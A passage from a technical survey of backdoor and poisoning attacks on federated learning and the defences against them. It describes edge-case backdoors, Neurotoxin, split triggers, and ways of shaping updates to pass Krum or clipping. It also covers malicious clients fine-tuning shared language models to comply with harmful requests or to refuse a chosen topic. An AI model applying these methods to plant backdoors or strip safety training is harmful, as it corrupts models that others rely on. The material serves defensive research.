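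They assumed that the attacker knew the clipping threshold. With 30 equal clients and a threshold of 3, one attacker can move the global model by at most 0.1 per round. The attacker therefore trained its model with projected gradient descent, pulling the weights back to within 0.1 of the global model after each stage of training. It then multiplied the resulting update by 30.

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. With one attacker in every round, limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A limit of 5 worked only when the server also added a little random noise to the model. Without any defence, the attack was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, and it became harder as the attacker targeted more writers.

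*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on about 88% of the targeted digits after 300 rounds. Clipping updates to a norm of 5 and adding noise reduced this to 16%. Sun and colleagues cautioned that a better attack might be possible within the same threshold, especially one planned over many rounds.

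Wang and colleagues replied by choosing different inputs. Honest clients with correctly labelled 7s repair some of the damage each time they train, but they cannot repair errors on inputs they don't have. An *edge-case* backdoor targets inputs that are plausible but very rare, so that hardly any honest client holds them:

- Photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, relabelled as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes.
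- The digit 7 as Swedish priests wrote it in old church records, relabelled as 1.
- Favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, relabelled as negative.
- Sentences about Athens, completed with an insulting word.

The attack had three versions. In the weakest, the attacker only changed its training data. In the other two, it also used projected gradient descent to stay within the clipping threshold, and in one of these it then scaled the result. One attacker took part every ten rounds, alongside nine honest clients.

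On CIFAR-10, data poisoning alone got past clipping and the geometric median but not Krum or Multi-Krum. Attacks that also controlled the size of the update got past every defence when carefully tuned. Krum helped these attackers, because whenever it chose the malicious update, the attacker's model replaced the global model without any scaling.

Adding enough noise stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy, more so on Southwest planes than on the whole test set. When ten honest clients held correctly labelled Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of them, and Multi-Krum selected them only when several appeared in the same round.

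The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues found that their attack weakened as honest clients held more of the rare images with correct labels, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. Sun and colleagues relied on honest clients holding correctly labeled examples, but an attacker can easily avoid this condition by choosing inputs that nobody else has. Few users ever encounter such inputs, which is a drawback for the attacker unless they plan to supply the input themselves. Wang and colleagues accept that few users would be affected and argue that the harm would fall on small groups, such as people with uncommon handwriting.

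Later tests have not confirmed that clipping and noise work as a general defence. In the repeat study, the attack success rate with clipping was still 60% to 70% on three Reddit tasks. On a sentiment task it was 43%, and adding noise lowered it only to about 35%. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested clipping with noise when four of 100 clients were malicious and used an ordinary pattern trigger. The attack success rate was 0.4% on MNIST digits, 66% on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, and 71% on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues' good result therefore seems to depend partly on the simplicity of digits.

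### Backdoors that last

Even without a defence, most backdoors fade once the attacker stops taking part, because updates from honest clients overwrite the weights that the backdoor depends on. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed that some weights are rarely overwritten. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, made up 94% of their text model, and clients change only the embeddings of words in their own data. A backdoor that depends on a rare phrase can therefore last a long time.

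Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, turned this observation into a method. It relies on the fact that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the change in each round:

1. The attacker takes the global model's latest change as a forecast of what honest clients will change next.
2. It marks the $k\%$ of parameters that changed most.
3. It trains on backdoored data as usual, but sets the gradient to zero for the marked parameters.

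Suppose four parameters changed by 0.9, 0.02, −0.7 and 0.01 in the last update. If the attacker avoids the half with the largest changes, it plants the backdoor in the second and fourth parameters, which honest clients will probably change little. In practice the attacker avoids only a small top-$k$ set, because a few parameters account for most of the change and the attacker needs the rest to learn the backdoor.

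The main test of the *Neurotoxin* backdoor used a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, with 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker sent about 0.2% of all updates, and the server clipped every update as tightly as it could without slowing training. An ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success 11 rounds after the attacker left, while Neurotoxin stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. Across ten language and image tasks, Neurotoxin typically doubled how long the backdoor lasted. It also made backdoors with single-word triggers possible, which honest updates had previously erased almost every time.

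The forecast in step 1 requires two successive global models. A hospital receives these routinely, but a phone that the server selects only once or twice does not. Lian and colleagues adapted the method for a single attacker on images and found that it did worse than a plain backdoor, though they warn that the original may be better tuned than their version. In Google's newer Gboard design, where phones only supply data, neither *Neurotoxin* nor model replacement is possible, but edge-case data poisoning still is.

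### Splitting the trigger, or adding attackers

An attacker who controls several clients can divide the trigger among them. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a pattern of four small bars among four malicious clients. Each client put only its own bar on its training images. When the attacker later used all four bars together, the global model responded more strongly than it did to any single bar.

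They compared this *distributed backdoor attack* with one attacker who used the whole pattern, keeping the total number of altered pixels about the same. On MNIST, 50 rounds after the attack, the split trigger still worked on 89% of images and the whole trigger on 21%. The distributed attack became a standard test for new defences, and many later attacks built on the idea that splitting a backdoor makes it stronger and harder to detect.

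Lian and colleagues showed that this comparison changes two things at once. The distributed attack splits the trigger, but it also uses four attackers instead of one, and four attackers send more poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies they reviewed had compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. They ran that comparison with three main arrangements:

- **A:** one attacker with the whole trigger.
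- **B:** four attackers, each with the whole trigger.
- **C:** four attackers, each with one piece.

The difference between B and A is the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between C and B is the effect of splitting. All arrangements used the same clients, data and client selection order. Each simulation had 100 clients with unevenly distributed labels and selected ten of them per round. Attackers took part for a limited period, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients. The study had 875 runs, including variations.

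Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration and every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. When the split and whole triggers were tuned equally, splitting the trigger changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The study also recreated the original one-off attack with scaled updates. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who attacked once, which reproduces the reported advantage. The rate for four attackers who each used the whole trigger was 22.8 points higher than the single attacker's. A single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so the number of malicious updates explains most of the gain.

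Splitting did help when the pieces were far apart. The original attack puts the bars close together in one corner of the image. The table shows how much more often the split trigger worked than the whole one on CIFAR-10, with the same four attackers, 100 rounds after they left:

| Position of the four pieces | Split minus whole trigger |
|---|---|
| Close together in one corner | −9.6 points |
| 8 pixels apart | +3.8 points |
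| One in each corner of the image | +16.6 points |

Training on pieces of a trigger also produces a different kind of backdoor. In models trained this way, the best single piece typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defence that removes only the response to the whole trigger could therefore leave a working piece behind. None of 15 defence and attack papers that used the distributed attack as a baseline checked for this. When Lian and colleagues tested three repair methods, no model stopped responding to the whole trigger while still responding to a piece. But after one of them, Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, the split corner trigger still worked 58% of the time, compared with 35% for the whole one.

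These results cover pattern triggers on images under plain averaging, with five repetitions per configuration. The corner experiments were added after the main results were known. The finding about extra attackers is better supported, since it held in every repetition.

### Filters built for backdoors

Clipping applies the same rule to every update. Other defences are designed to identify backdoored updates, and each relies on an assumption about how malicious clients differ from honest ones.

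**FoolsGold**, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, assumes that malicious clients resemble each other too much. Honest clients with different data send updates in different directions, while several fake clients with one goal keep pushing the same way. The server works as follows:

1. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these histories, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.
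3. It lowers the weight of each client according to its highest similarity to any other client, with a correction that protects honest clients who happen to resemble a malicious one.

If two fake clients have a similarity of 0.98 and an honest client's highest similarity is 0.2, the fakes end up with almost no weight. Unlike Krum or the median, the rule requires no estimate of $f$ and no honest majority. It fails against a lone attacker, whose history doesn't resemble any other client's. It also penalises honest clients whose data are alike, and it requires the server to recognise clients from round to round, which is impractical with anonymous phones that take part once or twice.

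**DeepSight** assumes that a backdoor attacker trains on narrower data than honest clients do, since many of the attacker's examples carry one target label. The server cannot see the data, but training on few labels mainly changes the parts of the last layer that belong to those labels, so DeepSight uses these changes to estimate how varied each client's labels were. It also feeds random inputs to each client's model and compares the outputs with the global model's. It then groups clients whose models look similar, discards groups with too many narrowly trained members, and clips the remaining updates.

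The assumption fails if the attacker mixes in enough varied clean data, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues already did by making two-thirds of each batch clean. It also fails when honest clients have narrow data. Judging groups of clients instead of individuals protects some of these clients, but narrow data is not evidence of an attack in a federation where most clients hold one or two classes.

**FLAME** combines three steps. The server clusters the clients' models by the angle between them and keeps the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients. It clips the remaining updates to the median length. It then adds noise in proportion to that length, enough to blur a backdoor that survived the earlier steps. Filtering first reduces the noise needed, so accuracy suffers less than with noise alone.

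FLAME assumes that most clients in each round are honest and that their updates point in roughly similar directions, unlike those of attackers. Attackers can rotate their updates towards the honest ones, and Lian and colleagues list a cooperative attack designed to do this against FLAME. Honest clients with unusual data fall outside the cluster of similar updates. In Lian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, FLAME admitted 22% of the malicious updates. The attack success rate was 28% under FLAME and 71% under clipping with noise, while clean accuracy was 81.5% and 86.6%, respectively.

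Multi-Krum did better in the same test, with an attack success rate of 9%, but the attackers had not adapted to it. In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) shaped backdoored updates to score well under Krum, with three malicious clients among the ten in each round. The attack success rate was 100% under Krum and 99.7% under Multi-Krum, with clean accuracy of about 92% and 93%. An ordinary scaled backdoor had attack success rates of only 8% and 5%, respectively.

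These filters all need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Other defences limit the effect of any update and come with a proof that a sufficiently small attack cannot change the model's prediction. *CRFL* (2021) does this by clipping and smoothing the model's parameters.

### Language models trained on harmful answers

Organisations that fine-tune a language model together face a targeted attack that needs no trigger. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests before release, but fine-tuning can undo this training, and in a federation one participant's fine-tuning affects everyone's model. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies malicious clients that train on harmful questions paired with helpful answers, aiming for a model that complies with harmful requests and otherwise behaves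 normally.

An attacker can easily get unsafe training data by extracting the answers labeled unsafe in public datasets made for safety research. Ye and colleagues also generated harmful questions and answers automatically with another language model. The attack is pure data poisoning, since the malicious clients run the standard training software.

Their federation had ten clients, three of them malicious, and the server selected three clients in each of 100 rounds. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so clients exchanged only those matrices. The share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge rated safe fell from 66% to 26% with one of the two harmful datasets and to 11% with the other. Scores on a general test of helpfulness hardly changed, so an operator who checked only those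 would miss the drop in safety.

None of the six defences that compare updates, including Krum, the median and FoolsGold, raised the share of safe answers by more than about five points across four combinations of honest and harmful data. Ye and colleagues attribute this to honest and malicious clients both training the model to answer the user's question directly and in detail, which makes their updates look alike even though the questions differ. When the researchers compared the updates of ten clients, four of them malicious, they found no separate cluster of attackers, and Krum gave no weight to two honest clients.

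The main experiment was also too small to be a fair test of some of these rules. With three updates per round, Krum's condition $n > 2f+2$ fails if even one client is malicious. By chance, about 18% of rounds would contain two or three malicious clients, enough to defeat the median as well. But the attack still worked with 50 and 100 clients, where Krum and DnC again gave little protection.

Ye and colleagues propose repairing the model after training instead of filtering updates. The server fine-tunes the final model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary questions with helpful answers and harmful questions with refusals. It can take these from existing datasets, generate them with another language model, or generate them with the attacked model itself, adding a reminder that the question is unsafe. The table shows the results for one combination of datasets:

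| Training | Answers rated safe | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| Attack, Krum (the best of the six) | 27.9% | 4.16 |
| Attack, repaired with existing data | 44.2% | 4.11 |
| Attack, repaired with another model's data | 84.2% | 4.23 |
| Attack, repaired with the attacked model's own data | 72.9% | 3.73 |

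By this measure, two of the three repairs left the model safer than one that was never attacked. The repair works because the server's operator knows how the model should behave. The operator can write harmful questions and refusals without knowing anything about the attacker, but has no such examples for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safe-FedLLM* that newer models are just as vulnerable. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the share of safe answers fell from 76% to 21% with 20% of clients malicious, and to 8% with 50% malicious. With 30% malicious, 15% of answers were safe under plain averaging and only 18% to 21% under Multi-Krum, FLAME and FoolsGold. With a different set of honest data, all three did slightly worse than averaging.

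Tao and colleagues nevertheless found that the updates contain enough information to identify the attackers. They trained a simple linear classifier, or *probe*, on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates before the federation started. For each update it computes

$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c),$$

where $x$ contains the changes to LoRA matrices in the model's first layer, $a$ and $c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the client is malicious. The server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average. In the 30% test, three versions of this defence kept 66% to 77% of answers safe. This is compatible with what Ye and colleagues saw. The difference between the two groups is too small to show up when a server compares whole updates, but a classifier that has seen labelled examples knows where to look.

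The probe needs examples of the attack in advance, so it may miss a kind of harmful data that nobody anticipated. It also becomes less reliable as the global model changes, so two of the three versions fix each client's weight after the early rounds. A client that behaves well until then could attack freely afterwards. The third version avoids this by having each client train a separate copy of the LoRA matrices solely for inspection. That works against data poisoning, but a client that controls its own software could train the inspected copy on clean data.

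*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients train on refusals to discuss a chosen topic, until the shared model refuses to discuss it with anyone. Honest safety training also teaches refusals, so refusing can be legitimate on one topic and the result of an attack on another. A server that tests only whether the model refuses harmful requests would miss this attack.

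Some clients contribute harmful data unintentionally, for example because their chat histories contain toxic material. *FedDetox* (2026) addresses this by cleaning the data on each device before training. It also cites evidence that poisoning 0.5% of the data can corrupt direct preference optimisation, a common form of safety training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Cleaning on the device protects against careless clients, but a malicious client can switch the cleaning off.

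## Trusted data, checks on hidden updates, and certificates

Ye and colleagues repaired their language models with examples of how the models should behave. A server can also use such examples during training to judge each update. Unlike rules that only compare updates with each other, this approach doesn't need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones.

Trusted data do not help when cryptography hides individual updates from the server. Researchers have addressed this problem with proofs about the hidden updates. Trusted data also do not guarantee any particular prediction, and researchers have used certificates to address that.

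### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, the *root dataset*, of about 100 examples. In each round the server trains on it just as a client would and gets its own update, $u_0$. It then treats each client's update $u_i$ as follows:

1. It computes a trust score, the cosine similarity between $u_i$ and $u_0$, with negative values set to zero:

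$$s_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle u_i, u_0\rangle}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_0\rVert}\right).$$

2. It rescales $u_i$ to the length of $u_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores:

$$A(u_1,\dots,u_n) = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i .$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is $(1, 0)$. Two honest and two malicious clients take part:

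| Client | Update sent | Cosine | Score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest | (1.2, −1.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Malicious | (−20, 0) | −1 | 0 | ignored |
| Malicious | (30, 40) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Plain averaging gives $(3, 9.75)$. FLTrust gives $(0.68, 0.24)$, compared with $(0.71, 0)$ without the malicious clients. The last client still moves the second parameter, but only by also moving the first in the right direction. An update at angle $\theta$ to $u_0$ gets weight $\cos\theta$ and pushes sideways by $\sin\theta$. The product $\cos\theta\sin\theta$ is largest at 45 degrees, where the forward and sideways pushes are equal.

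Cao and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on unevenly distributed MNIST digits. The full method reached 95% accuracy without an attack. Keeping negative scores lowered accuracy to 72% without an attack and to about 10% under most attacks. Without rescaling, a scaled backdoor lowered accuracy to 6%. Training on the 100 root examples alone gave 79%, so using the clients' data added 16 percentage points.

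On CIFAR-10, FLTrust reached 82% accuracy without an attack and 80% when 20 of 100 clients carried out an attack that Cao and colleagues designed against it. The accuracy of median aggregation fell from 75% to 25% under an attack tailored to the trimmed mean. Against FLTrust, the scaled backdoor succeeded on at most 3% of triggered inputs on all six datasets. FLTrust withstood its tailored attack when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

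The accompanying theorem allows any number of malicious clients, but it assumes a bowl-shaped loss, a single local step, and root and client data drawn from the same distribution. Its error bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/m_0}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $m_0$ is the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

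Collecting the root data need not take much work. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google asking employees to type on Gboard. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes a provider that trains the first version of a model on its own clean data and keeps 100 images per class as root data. The formula fails if every score is zero, so in that case the paper has the server apply its own update. The root data must be clean, and Cao and colleagues accept that an insider could defeat the method by poisoning the data.

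### Choosing models by their loss

A server can test each client's model on the trusted data instead of comparing directions. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method that needs only an honest server and one honest client. The server computes the loss of every returned model and groups the losses into two clusters, initialized at the lowest and highest loss. It averages the models in the low-loss cluster and discards the others, so it doesn't need to estimate the number of malicious clients.

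A short argument shows why one honest client can be enough. Let $F_0$ be the loss on the trusted data and $F$ the true loss, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If the server adopts the single model with the lowest trusted loss, then

$$F(w_{t+1}) \;\le\; F_0(w_{t+1}) + \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}F_0(w_i) + \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}F(w_i) + 2\delta ,$$

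where $S$ is the set of honest clients. The middle step holds because the lowest loss of all cannot exceed the honest clients' average. The malicious models have dropped out, and only the mismatch $\delta$ remains. The argument covers the version that picks one model, whereas the tested method averages a whole cluster.

The tests had ten clients with IID data, five of them malicious. The attack began in round 15 of 50. Accuracy under label flipping was:

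| Rule | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| Median | 33.2% | 41.3% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 48.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1% | 49.8% |
| Loss-based clustering | 64.9% | 98.4% |

Half the clients were malicious, more than the median or Krum can tolerate in theory, so it is no surprise that both methods failed on MNIST. The server also had a lot of trusted data, with about 5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10. That is as many as each client had and 50 times as many as FLTrust used.

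Attackers who cooperate can exploit the clustering of losses, a case that Kritharakis and colleagues exclude. Suppose two honest models have losses of 0.40 and 0.45, and two malicious ones have 1.0 and 1.1. If a fifth client sends a ruined model with a loss of 50, the clusters form around 0.40 and 50, and the other four models all fall in the low-loss group. The ruined model is rejected, but the other two malicious models are accepted. Backdoored models can also pass, because they behave normally on clean data and so have a low trusted loss.

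### Trusted data unlike the clients'

A server's small dataset may differ from its clients' data, which can lead FLTrust to ignore honest clients. In the earlier example of client drift, the best model for two honest clients was at 3, but client 1 alone would move to 0 and client 2 to 4. If the server's data resemble client 2's, FLTrust gives client 1 a score of zero and the model settles at 4. The average loss there is 4, compared with 3 at the best point, even though neither client is malicious.

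Cao and colleagues tested a milder version by drawing a growing share of the root examples from one class. The accuracy of FLTrust on CIFAR-10 was:

| Share of root data from one class | No attack | Attack tailored to FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

At 60%, the model's accuracy is almost normal until somebody attacks it, so an operator who checks only clean accuracy would not notice that the root data had become too skewed to protect the model. *XFED* reports a milder effect on a dataset of customers' purchases. When the share rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the damage from the paper's own attack rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the root examples came from the same pool as the clients' data, so the two differed only in their mix of classes.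 Employees' typing could differ from the public's in many other ways.

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, put the mismatch into a formula. Their method, like FLTrust, weights clients by their agreement with a trusted gradient. With $F_0$ for the server's loss and $F_S$ for the honest clients' average loss, they assume

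$$\lVert\nabla F_0(w)-\nabla F_S(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \eta_0 + \eta_1\lVert\nabla F_S(w)\rVert^2, \qquad \eta_1 < 1 .$$

With small steps and enough rounds, the bound on the average squared gradient falls to about $2\eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$ but no lower. The share of malicious clients affects how many rounds this takes but not the remaining error, which depends on the quality of the server's own data. Without trusted data, the remaining error would depend on the number of attackers.

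One remedy is to correct doubtful updates instead of discarding them. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) replaces each update with a blend of the client's direction and the server's:

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{\lVert u_0\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,u_i + \lambda_i u_0, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,(1-\cos_i),$$

where $\cos_i$ is the cosine similarity with $u_0$ and the experiments set $c = 0.5$. An update that agrees with the server's stays as it is. One at right angles becomes half client and half server, while FLTrust would ignore it. An exactly opposite one becomes the server's own update.

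When 30% of the 40 clients reversed their updates, this method beat FLTrust on CIFAR-10 by 13.4 and 9.8 points at two levels of label skew. Removing three classes from the trusted data lowered its accuracy, but it still did better than FLTrust with all classes present. Part of this success probably comes from the server's own data, since the root dataset held 3,000 images and the average client only 1,250. The blend also cannot salvage client 1's update in the drift example, because that update points directly away from the server's.

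*FoggyTrust* (2026) instead proposes separate trusted datasets for groups of similar clients, which requires the operator to know the groups and collect data for each. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026), the trusted data can be poor. The server uses them to filter the updates, takes the geometric median of those that remain, clips the result, and then continues training on the same data.

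For handwritten characters, the server's data were 900 images generated from a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, they were 900 photographs from another dataset, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class. Mai and colleagues report large gains in accuracy under a mixture of sign flipping and label flipping, in some cases with more than half the clients malicious. Such crude substitutes are easy to get, so this is the most practical of the three remedies for an operator without representative data.

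None of these methods directly addresses the attack in which clients train a language model on harmful answers. Honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer helpfully, so both would probably score high on a trusted dataset of ordinary questions. To tell them apart, the trusted data would have to include harmful questions paired with refusals.

### When the server sees only the sum

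Every method so far in this section examines individual updates, which secure aggregation hides because they can reveal private data. In the common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, the *mask*, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.8, 1.0 and −20. A and B agree on 7, A and C on −3, and B and C on 5:

- A sends 0.8 + 7 − 3 = 4.8.
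- B sends 1.0 − 7 + 5 = −1.0.
- C sends −20 + 3 − 5 = −22.

The server adds these up and gets −18.2, the true sum, because the masks cancel. In real protocols, the masks make each message alone look like random noise. The server can see that something is wrong with the sum but not that C caused it. It cannot compute a trust score for C or clip C's update. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would not comply.

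*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) describes a conflict between privacy and the need to see clients' updates in order to filter them. One attempt to resolve it that the paper mentions is FedGT, which borrows from the pooled testing of blood samples. The server learns the sums of updates from several overlapping groups of clients, and it suspects a client if all of that client's groups look bad. This gives up some privacy, since a sum over a small group reveals more than a sum over everyone.

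Their own method tracks the training loss that each client reports and reduces the weight of clients whose loss jumps or stalls. With one malicious client among five, it raised accuracy on MNIST from 41% to 84%. But that client attacked by misreporting its loss, and one that poisoned its update while reporting a plausible loss would escape this check.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

Cryptography can restore one check, on the size of each update. The client proves that its hidden update is within a limit without revealing the update. *RoFL* (2021) combines two tools for this purpose. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the value inside and the sender cannot change it later. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A round works roughly like this:

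1. Each client sends a commitment to every entry of its update.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed entries respect the limit.
3. It sends its masked update, as in ordinary secure aggregation.
4. The server checks the proofs, combines the commitments into a commitment to the sum, and checks that it matches the sum of the masked updates.

Step 4 stops a client from committing to a small update and sending a large one. In the earlier five-client clipping example, with a limit of 1.5, the client that would have sent −20 can send nothing lower than −1.5. If it sends −1.5, the average is 0.56, the same as if the server had clipped the update.

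RoFL can bound the length of the whole update or the size of its largest entry, and the choice affects how large a malicious update can be. If a million entries vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, an honest update has a length of about 1, and its largest entry is about 0.005. With a limit of 0.005 per entry, an attacker could set every entry to 0.005 and send an update five times as long as an honest one.

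*EIFFeL* (2021) goes further and supports any check that the designers can write as a formula. The survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) includes cosine similarity among these checks, so in principle a server could apply a test like FLTrust's to updates it cannot see. EIFFeL also protects clients against a server that breaks the protocol, while RoFL assumes the server follows the protocol but may try to learn about clients' data. In RoFL, one invalid input makes the final sum unusable, so a malicious client can waste a round by sending one.

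These protocols require a lot of communication. *ByzSFL* (2025) says that RoFL's commitment for every entry adds a large amount. A commitment on a common 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 32 bytes, while a parameter usually takes 4, so a 4-megabyte update would need at least 32 megabytes of commitments. EIFFeL's communication grows with the square of the number of clients. A round with 6,500 phones, as in the Japanese Gboard run, would need 16,900 times as much as a round with 50 clients. EIFFeL therefore suits a small group of hospitals better than thousands of phones.

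Several protocols reduce this overhead. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) describes ACORN, which builds its checks on a form of secure aggregation that uses little bandwidth. According to the paper, neither RoFL nor ACORN supports Byzantine-robust aggregation. The paper's own protocol, RiseFL, supports it and saves computation by checking the size of an update probabilistically instead of exactly. Other systems split the work among several servers, which has less overhead but fails if the servers collude.

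Checking a random sample of the entries, as the protocol zPROBE does, is a riskier way to reduce computation. If the server checks 1% of the entries and an attacker makes a single entry enormous, the server misses it 99% of the time. *ByzSFL* raises this objection, which is serious because a few extreme parameters can ruin a neural network.

Trusted hardware could remove the need for proofs. A protected program like the one in Google's newer Gboard design could inspect individual contributions directly, as long as clients trust the hardware.

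### What a bounded update can still do

A norm bound limits how far a client can push the model, but not the direction. It stops model replacement, but not the attack in *A Little Is Enough*, whose updates are no larger than honest ones, or the edge-case backdoors that Wang and colleagues designed to stay within a known clipping threshold. It also does little against data poisoning, because an update computed honestly from false data is usually of normal size.

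Proofs of a bounded norm protect large federations of phones best, but these are also where the cryptography adds the most overhead. If each update's norm is limited to $\tau$, one malicious phone among 6,500 can shift the average by at most 0.015% of $\tau$, while one malicious hospital among ten can shift it by up to 10% of $\tau$, in the same direction every round.

### Voting among separately trained models

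Filters and bounds make attacks harder, but a new attack may still get through. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's prediction for a particular input. The simplest way to get one, used by FLCert, is to divide the clients into separate groups, train a global model on each group, and take a vote of the models' predictions for each input.

Suppose 20 groups vote 14 to 6 for "cat" over "dog". Each client belongs to one group, so a malicious client can corrupt at most one model and change at most one vote. With $f$ malicious clients, the worst case is that $f$ models switch from "cat" to "dog", which leaves $14-f$ votes against $6+f$. "Cat" still wins if

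$$14 - f > 6 + f, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f < 4 .$$

Up to 3 malicious clients therefore cannot change the answer, but 4 could tie the vote at 10 to 10. In general, if the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up $b$, the answer is safe from $f$ malicious clients when $f < (a-b)/2$. An operator who sees a 14 to 6 vote after training, and is confident that at most 3 clients were malicious, can conclude that the answer would have been the same without them.

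The proof makes no assumption about what the malicious clients send, so it covers backdoors, untargeted attacks and attacks not yet invented. It holds no matter how much the clients' data differ. The method is also compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the updates within each group.

The certificate's weakness is that it is stated as a number of malicious clients rather than a share of all clients. With 20 groups, it covers at most 9 malicious clients even when the vote is unanimous, which is 0.9% of a federation of 1,000. To tolerate 0.1% of the 35.5 million phones in the Japanese Gboard run, or 35,500 phones, an operator would need more than 71,000 separate models, each trained on about 500 phones. More groups allow a stronger certificate but leave each model with less data, which lowers its accuracy and tends to make the votes closer.

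### Smoothing the parameters

CRFL, which the discussion of backdoors mentioned briefly, keeps a single global model and gets its certificate from random noise:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates, clips the length of the whole global model's parameter vector, and adds Gaussian noise to it.
2. After training, the server makes many copies of the final model and adds fresh noise to each.
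3. For each input, the copies vote and the most common answer wins.

The vote changes only gradually when the underlying model changes. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gives the winning answer, $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. A general result on Gaussian smoothing guarantees the same answer from any model whose parameters lie within a distance of

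$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of the original. With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the distance is $1.28\sigma$. CRFL's proof uses its own version of this condition and adds a bound on how far an attack could have moved the model. Noise from later rounds helps here, because it blurs the difference that the attack made.

The certificate covers backdoors within stated limits on the number of malicious clients, the share of their examples they poison, the size of the trigger, and the factor by which they scale their updates. For each input, it guarantees that the model gives the same answer it would have given without the backdoor. It is narrower than the voting certificate, which holds whatever the malicious clients do. Both concern attacks on training, and certificates against altered inputs need different proofs.

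The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In a model with a million parameters, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter has a length of about $1{,}000\sigma$, nearly 800 times the certified distance of $1.28\sigma$. Noise this large reduces the model's accuracy.

### The price in accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the cost on CIFAR-10 images spread unevenly over 1,000 clients, with no attack:

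| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% |
| Voting among separately trained models | 74.2% |
| CRFL | 64.1% |

They also found that the memory a client needs grows with the number of models. Twenty models of 10 million four-byte parameters would take 800 megabytes on a phone, compared with 40 megabytes for one.

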